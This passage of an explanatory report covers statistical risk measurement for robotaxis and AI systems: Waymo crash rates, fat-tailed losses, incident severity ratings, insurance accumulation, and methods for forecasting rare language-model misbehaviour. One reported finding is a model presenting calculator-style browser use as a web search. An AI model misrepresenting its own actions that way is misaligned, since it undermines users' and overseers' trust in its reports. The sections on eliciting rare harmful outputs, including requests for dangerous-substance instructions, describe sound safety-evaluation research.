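The IIHS study is an outside check on the method more than on the raw data. It classified the crashes independently and used police records for human drivers, but the mileage and crash descriptions came from Waymo. The human rates also exclude freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't operate during the study. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That is a benefit of robotaxis, but it doesn't mean they drive better.

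According to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, the American insurers' association NAMIC still wants credible data on how frequent and costly claims are, and on who caused the crashes, before insurers lower prices. IIHS calls the results encouraging on a limited scale but considers the federal data system too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues had to read the crash descriptions one by one, which they call unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

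### Old shares and new cities

Outdated mileage shares can distort comparisons between cities, even within one company. The paper on pricing liability counts 648 Waymo crashes in the four cities from June 2025 to April 2026, this time including minor ones, and estimates that Waymo drove about 116 million miles. It divides those miles among the cities by each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. Phoenix, where Waymo launched first, gets 40 percent. But Waymo's newer totals imply that Phoenix had only 26 percent of the miles in the first half of 2026, while Los Angeles had 32 percent.

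| City | Crashes | Per million miles, using shares of all miles to December 2025 | Per million miles, using shares of miles in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.2 | 5.7 |

The crashes span both years, so the true rates probably lie between the last two columns. Austin's crash rate appears to be 3.5 times Phoenix's with the older shares and 1.3 times with the newer ones. An insurer who set prices from the older shares would overcharge in the newest city only because driving there had grown fastest.

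Waymo's overall injury-crash rate also depends on its mix of cities. If each city's rate had stayed at the level Waymo now publishes, the change in mix from 2024 to early 2026 would have raised the overall rate by 8 percent. A change in the overall rate of one company's deployment can therefore conceal a change in where its product operates.

New deployments have too few events for a reliable rate. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo crashed 3 percent more often than human drivers in Austin, but that estimate is based on two crashes in about 0.6 million miles. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, compared with a human rate of 3.5. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark. Tesla's robotaxis in the same city had four reported crashes in roughly their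 first 250,000 miles, according to TechSpot, which took the mileage from an earnings call. That is 16 per million miles, almost three times the 5.6 implied by Waymo's 648 crashes. But four crashes are compatible with any rate from about 4 to 41 per million miles, and Tesla's cars carried human safety monitors.

Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo's record is too short to show much about deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS study, about 0.022 fatal crash involvements per million miles, we would expect about 1.1 in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would also have had none about one time in three. By June 2026, Waymo had driven far enough that we would expect six at the human rate. Waymo combines fatal crashes with serious injuries, and its published percentages imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 at the human rate. This is strong evidence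 of fewer serious crashes, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Even if all three crashes were fatal, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of having three or fewer.

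## Estimating the worst losses from a short record

The rate of fatal robotaxi crashes is hard to measure because they are rare, but each one adds only one to the count. Losses in money or lives can differ by a factor of a million, and the worst may exceed all earlier ones combined. A regulator can therefore know the average loss exactly and still know very little about *tail risk*, the chance and size of losses far larger than usual.

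### Three patterns of loss with the same average

The *expected loss* is the average loss across everything that could happen. A *high quantile* is a loss that few incidents exceed. For example, only one incident in a hundred exceeds the 99th percentile. The *largest loss* is the loss from the worst incident in a record, and it tends to rise as the record gets longer. The three invented patterns below all have the same expected loss.

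| Loss per incident | Expected loss | 99th percentile | Typical largest of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $110,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Power law with exponent 1.1 and a minimum of $10,000 | $110,000 | $660,000 | $43 million |
| $110 million once in 1,000 incidents, otherwise nothing | $110,000 | $0 | $110 million |

The last pattern has the largest single loss but the lowest 99th percentile, which is possible because a quantile doesn't depend on the size of the losses above it. An insurer who collected $110,000 per incident would break even in the long run on all three, but would need far larger reserves for the second and third.

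### Why the sample mean is usually too low

If losses follow a power law with an exponent ζ above 1, their mean is ζ/(ζ−1) times the minimum loss, or 11 times the minimum when ζ is 1.1. Losses larger than x times the minimum account for 1/x^(ζ−1) of that mean. Suppose a regulator has a record of 100 losses, with ζ at 1.1 and a minimum of $10,000. The largest is typically about 66 times the minimum, or $660,000. Losses above that level account for about two thirds of the true mean, so most of the expected loss comes from incidents worse than any the regulator is likely to have seen.

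The average of the 100 losses will typically be around $50,000, less than half of the true mean of $110,000. The sample mean is still unbiased, because a few records contain an enormous loss that pulls their average far above the true mean. But for exponents ζ between 1 and 2, the chance that the sample mean is too low approaches 1/ζ in long records. At an exponent of 1.1, about ten regulators in eleven would underestimate the expected loss. More data helps slowly, and even in a record of 10,000 losses, those larger than the typical maximum account for 43 percent of the true mean.

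Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found this problem in 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The mean toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. From the largest third of the epidemics, they estimated a tail exponent of about 0.6 (reported as its inverse, 1.62). An exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean, but they call the mean only "apparently" infinite because an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. With the world's population as the upper limit, they estimated a mean of 7 million. For armed conflicts, Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the true mean at three or more times the sample mean.

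These corrections depend on the limit. With the exponent that Cirillo and Taleb estimated, doubling the maximum possible toll would raise the average toll of the large epidemics by about 30 percent. World population is a natural limit for epidemics, but the limit for an AI incident could be one company's assets, the money in a payment system or a large part of a national economy.

These estimates depend even more on the exponent. For the epidemic data, the range within two standard errors is about 0.4 to 1.7, which is too wide to show whether the mean would be infinite without a limit. The regulator with 100 losses has a similar problem, because the Hill estimator's standard error is 0.11. An estimate one standard error too high implies a mean of $58,000, while an estimate one standard error too low implies an infinite mean. Taleb argues in his book that the exponent is less noisy than the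 sample mean, but that doesn't help much when the exponent is near 1, because a small error in it then causes a very large error in the expected loss.

### Size multiplied by severity

Suppose a fault affects every use of a deployment and causes the same loss each time. The total loss is then the deployment's size times the loss per use. If size and loss per use are independent, whichever has the heavier tail determines the tail of the total loss.

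Suppose deployment sizes have an exponent of 1.1 and losses per use an exponent of 2, both with a minimum of 1. If the loss per use is L, the total exceeds x when the size exceeds x/L, which has a chance of L^1.1/x^1.1. Averaging over L leaves x^1.1 in the denominator, so the total also has an exponent of 1.1. The loss per use only multiplies the chance of a huge total by the average of L^1.1, which is 2.2. If every use caused the average loss of 2, the multiplier would be almost the same, 2.1.

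If the exponents were swapped, severity would set the exponent of the total's tail and size would supply the multiplier. If both exponents were 1.1, the total would have a slightly heavier tail than either size or severity. A total of more than 1,000 would be 8.6 times as likely as a size of more than 1,000.

Severity may depend on size, because large operators can afford better safeguards and popular products attract more attackers. The next table assumes that the loss per use rises or falls as a power of size, and that sizes have an exponent of 1.1.

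| Loss per use at a deployment 1,000 times as large | Tail exponent of the total loss |
|---|---|
| One thirty-second as high | 2.2 |
| A quarter as high | 1.4 |
| The same | 1.1 |
| Twice as high | 1.0 |
| Four times as high | 0.9 |

Strong safeguards at the largest deployments could make extreme total losses rare enough for ordinary averaging to work. But if a deployment a thousand times as large has just twice the loss per use, the mean becomes infinite unless something limits the losses. To tell which case applies, a regulator would need data on both losses and use at deployments of many sizes, and incident databases don't record use.

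Other harms affect one user at a time. If every use carries the same small chance of an extreme loss, a deployment's chance of causing the worst loss equals its share of use. In the country where one giant deployment handles 90 percent of conversations, the worst loss would come from that deployment 90 percent of the time. If extreme losses were ten times as likely per use at the small deployments, perhaps because some of them can move money, the worst loss would come from a small deployment 53 percent of the time.

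### What severity ratings leave out

Public data on AI incidents rarely give losses in money. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* instead rates severity from 1, for negligible harm, to 5. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses its ratings of 1,498 incidents. Each incident has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten categories. The data also contain zeros, which the main analysis treats as no recorded harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5.

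These figures look heavy-tailed, but the ratings are *ordinal*, meaning they give an order without distances. Estimating a tail exponent requires actual sizes, because the exponent depends on the ratios between them. Suppose 300 incidents are rated 2 or higher, ten of those are rated 5, and a rating of 2 starts at $10,000. If a rating of 5 starts at $100,000, the implied exponent is 1.5. If it starts at $10 million, the exponent is 0.5. The same ratings therefore fit both a finite mean and an infinite one. The top rating also has no upper limit, so losses of $20 million and $20 billion could both be rated 5.

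The ratings are also noisy. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Harmonics* that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently, which is why the paper uses only the order of the ratings.

Giudici and colleagues measure concentration with a version of the Gini coefficient, a common index of inequality. Their version measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five ratings, not how unevenly harm is spread over incidents. Environmental harm has the highest value, 0.461. If every incident had the same rating, whether 1 or 5, the index would be 0.462. According to MIT, only one incident is rated above 1 for direct environmental damage. So environmental harm ranks highest because almost all of its ratings are negligible.

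Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index value doesn't by itself mean greater severity, but they also suggest that high-scoring categories may need a closer look. The index gives no reason to look more closely at environmental harm. Another index in the same paper does use the order of the ratings, and it ranks malicious content first for direct harm and environmental damage last.

### Comparisons with operational and cyber losses

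Companies do put a money value on *operational losses*, which come from fraud, human error and failed systems. Cirillo and Taleb know of no losses as erratic as epidemic deaths except war casualties and operational losses. They describe the mean of operational losses as apparently infinite, which corresponds to an exponent of 1 or less. AI agents that handle payments or contracts could cause the same kinds of losses, so an exponent near 1 is a reasonable case to test, though it is not an estimate for AI.

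Cyber insurance is another close comparison. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that insurers have struggled for decades with rare, very large cyber losses. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the paper puts the American losses at tens of billions of dollars.

The paper argues that AI agents are not just another cyber risk. Ordinary software usually has a limited purpose and behaves predictably, while agents accept open-ended instructions, and attackers can manipulate them in plain language. Employees also fall for deceptive messages, but a single update can change many agents at once. These differences could make the tail of AI losses heavier than that of cyber losses, but they aren't enough to estimate the tail exponent.

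### From a test to a billion queries a day

A developer can try to estimate how often rare failures happen before they cause any losses. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves in one query out of 100 million and receives a billion queries a day. It will misbehave about ten times a day. A test with a million representative queries has about a 1 percent chance of catching a single case. If the test finds none, the developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about three per million, which would be about 3,000 cases a day. Finding at least one case with 95 percent probability would take about 300 million queries.

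Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a probability of one in a million even if the model has never misbehaved on it. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every test query and take the ten highest.
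2. Transform each probability p into −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that near the top these scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

For example, if the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent shrinks by a quarter for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in a million would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁵, or 0.3 percent.

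Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all test sizes, 72 percent of forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method that assumed a lognormal distribution had a larger average error, 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

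The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion spans six. Jones and colleagues also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model. If one phrase triggers the one-in-100-million behaviour and that phrase becomes a thousand times as common, ten cases a day become 10,000, an increase that no extrapolation from the earlier queries would predict.

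Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little compute but leaves out harmful answers that are worded differently. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter a model so that it misbehaves more often, sample its answers, and weight each one to correct for the alteration, so an answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. This takes a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as sampling the original model directly, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000.

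Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a query often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about one in a million to 19 percent. They still predicted the worst risk among unseen queries well, but the test was fairly easy. The unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and because they split the rewrites at random, most unseen queries had close variants in the test set. The method also requires access to the model's internals and relies on another AI model to judge harm. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the altered model by repeatedly shifting effort toward partly written answers that seem likely to turn harmful.

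OpenAI has checked forecasts of model misbehaviour against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. The model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, compared with a forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

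For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but it did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and the one-in-100-million behaviour is 500 times rarer than that.

### Falling incident rates and rising maximum losses

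Even a good forecast of how often a model misbehaves does not show how large each loss will be. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that incidents are becoming less frequent relative to use, while the loss per incident is rising. From 2023 to 2025, an index of incidents with leading AI models grew by about 100 percent a year and an index of their use by about 350 percent, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. The paper cautions that the data are noisy, cover a short period and combine very different phenomena. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the indices, also has a commercial interest in the insurance market.

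The largest losses appear to be growing. The paper's examples start with an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022. In 2025, a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Lawsuits over deaths could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

The largest loss can rise each year just because there are more incidents, even if they aren't becoming more severe. If the number of incidents doubles every year and severity keeps following the same power law with an exponent of 1.1, the typical largest loss of the year grows by 88 percent annually. After three years, it would be 6.6 times as large. The jump from an airline refund to tens of millions is far greater, so more incidents alone probably don't explain it. But these cases were chosen for the paper as illustrations, and a sum claimed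 in a lawsuit isn't a measured loss.

Incidents doubled each year even though the rate per use fell, because use more than doubled. Both trends can continue together, so an insurer could pay more every year while the product becomes safer per use.

### When many policies pay at once

Insurers normally reduce risk by selling many policies, but this works poorly when losses have a very heavy tail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that if the tail is heavy enough, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums. For independent losses without an upper limit, the threshold is a tail exponent of 1, and lower exponents mean heavier tails. At 0.8, doubling the number of policies multiplies the typical total loss by 2.4 but only doubles the premiums. At 1.1, pooling still helps, but doubling the number of policies reduces the typical error in the average loss by only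 about 6 percent.

*Accumulation risk*, the chance that one event triggers many policies, can cause the same problem even when each loss is capped. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of paying $10 million in a given year.

| What triggers the policies | Expected yearly payout | Payout in a 1-in-100 year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | $100 million | $180 million |
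| Failures of three models, each used by a third of customers | $100 million | $3.3 billion |
| One failure that hits every customer | $100 million | $10 billion |

In the second row, the insurer pays nothing in about 97 years out of 100. About three decades in four would therefore pass without a claim, even though such a decade would look like evidence of low risk.

Besides shared models, the paper lists cloud companies and widely used tools that connect agents to other software as sources of accumulation. Three cloud companies supply about 60 percent of the computing on which AI agents run. A court ruling that expands liability could raise claims against thousands of companies without any technical failure. Agents might also trigger one another, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. Most application developers reduce the risk by keeping a backup with another model provider,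 and frequent updates can remove a shared weakness before anyone exploits it.

Insurers that sell explicit AI coverage currently limit their exposure by excluding large failures at model providers and capping policies at tens of millions of dollars. This leaves their customers with the extreme losses. Claims data from these policies would understate tail risk, because the exclusions and caps remove the largest losses from the record. The paper also estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in older policies that don't mention this risk or include it in their price.

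### Scenarios for the largest deployments

A regulator can estimate what a serious failure at each of the few largest deployments would cost, instead of fitting a tail to past losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers use such scenarios for AI catastrophes, as they already do for cyberattacks. Each scenario should define the event, trace how losses spread, and estimate the probable maximum loss or the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years.

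Suppose 2,000 companies use the same AI agent to pay their bills, and it sends $200 million a day. A faulty update makes it send some of the money to the wrong accounts.

| Share of money misdirected | Loss if noticed after 6 hours | Loss if noticed after 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $200 million |

The calculation doesn't use a tail exponent. The losses differ by a factor of 400, but the table shows what causes the difference and what the operator could change. A control that halts payments after $20 million has gone to unfamiliar accounts would cap the loss near that amount, unless the faulty update also disabled the control.

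A list based on user numbers can miss powerful agents with few users, so the regulator also needs to rank deployments by what they can do. Analysts can also miss an entire kind of failure, particularly one that arises from interactions between deployments. Cirillo and Taleb object that under heavy tails, uncertain inputs can invalidate scenario analyses as easily as single forecasts. In the payment example, a small chance that nobody notices the failure for a month could add more to the expected loss than all the cases in the table.

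The probabilities are even harder to check than the losses. If analysts estimate that a loss occurs once in 250 years, and they are right, the chance of 25 years without it is 90 percent. If it actually occurs once in 50 years, the chance is still 60 percent, so 25 years without the loss would barely help analysts tell which frequency is right.

Scenario work has succeeded with little data before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that insurers rated nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy as early as the 1970s, and attributes much of that accuracy to engineers' inspections of the plants. But it estimates that the cycle of development, use and learning takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents. An inspector's findings about an AI agent could be out of date before the policy comes up for renewal.
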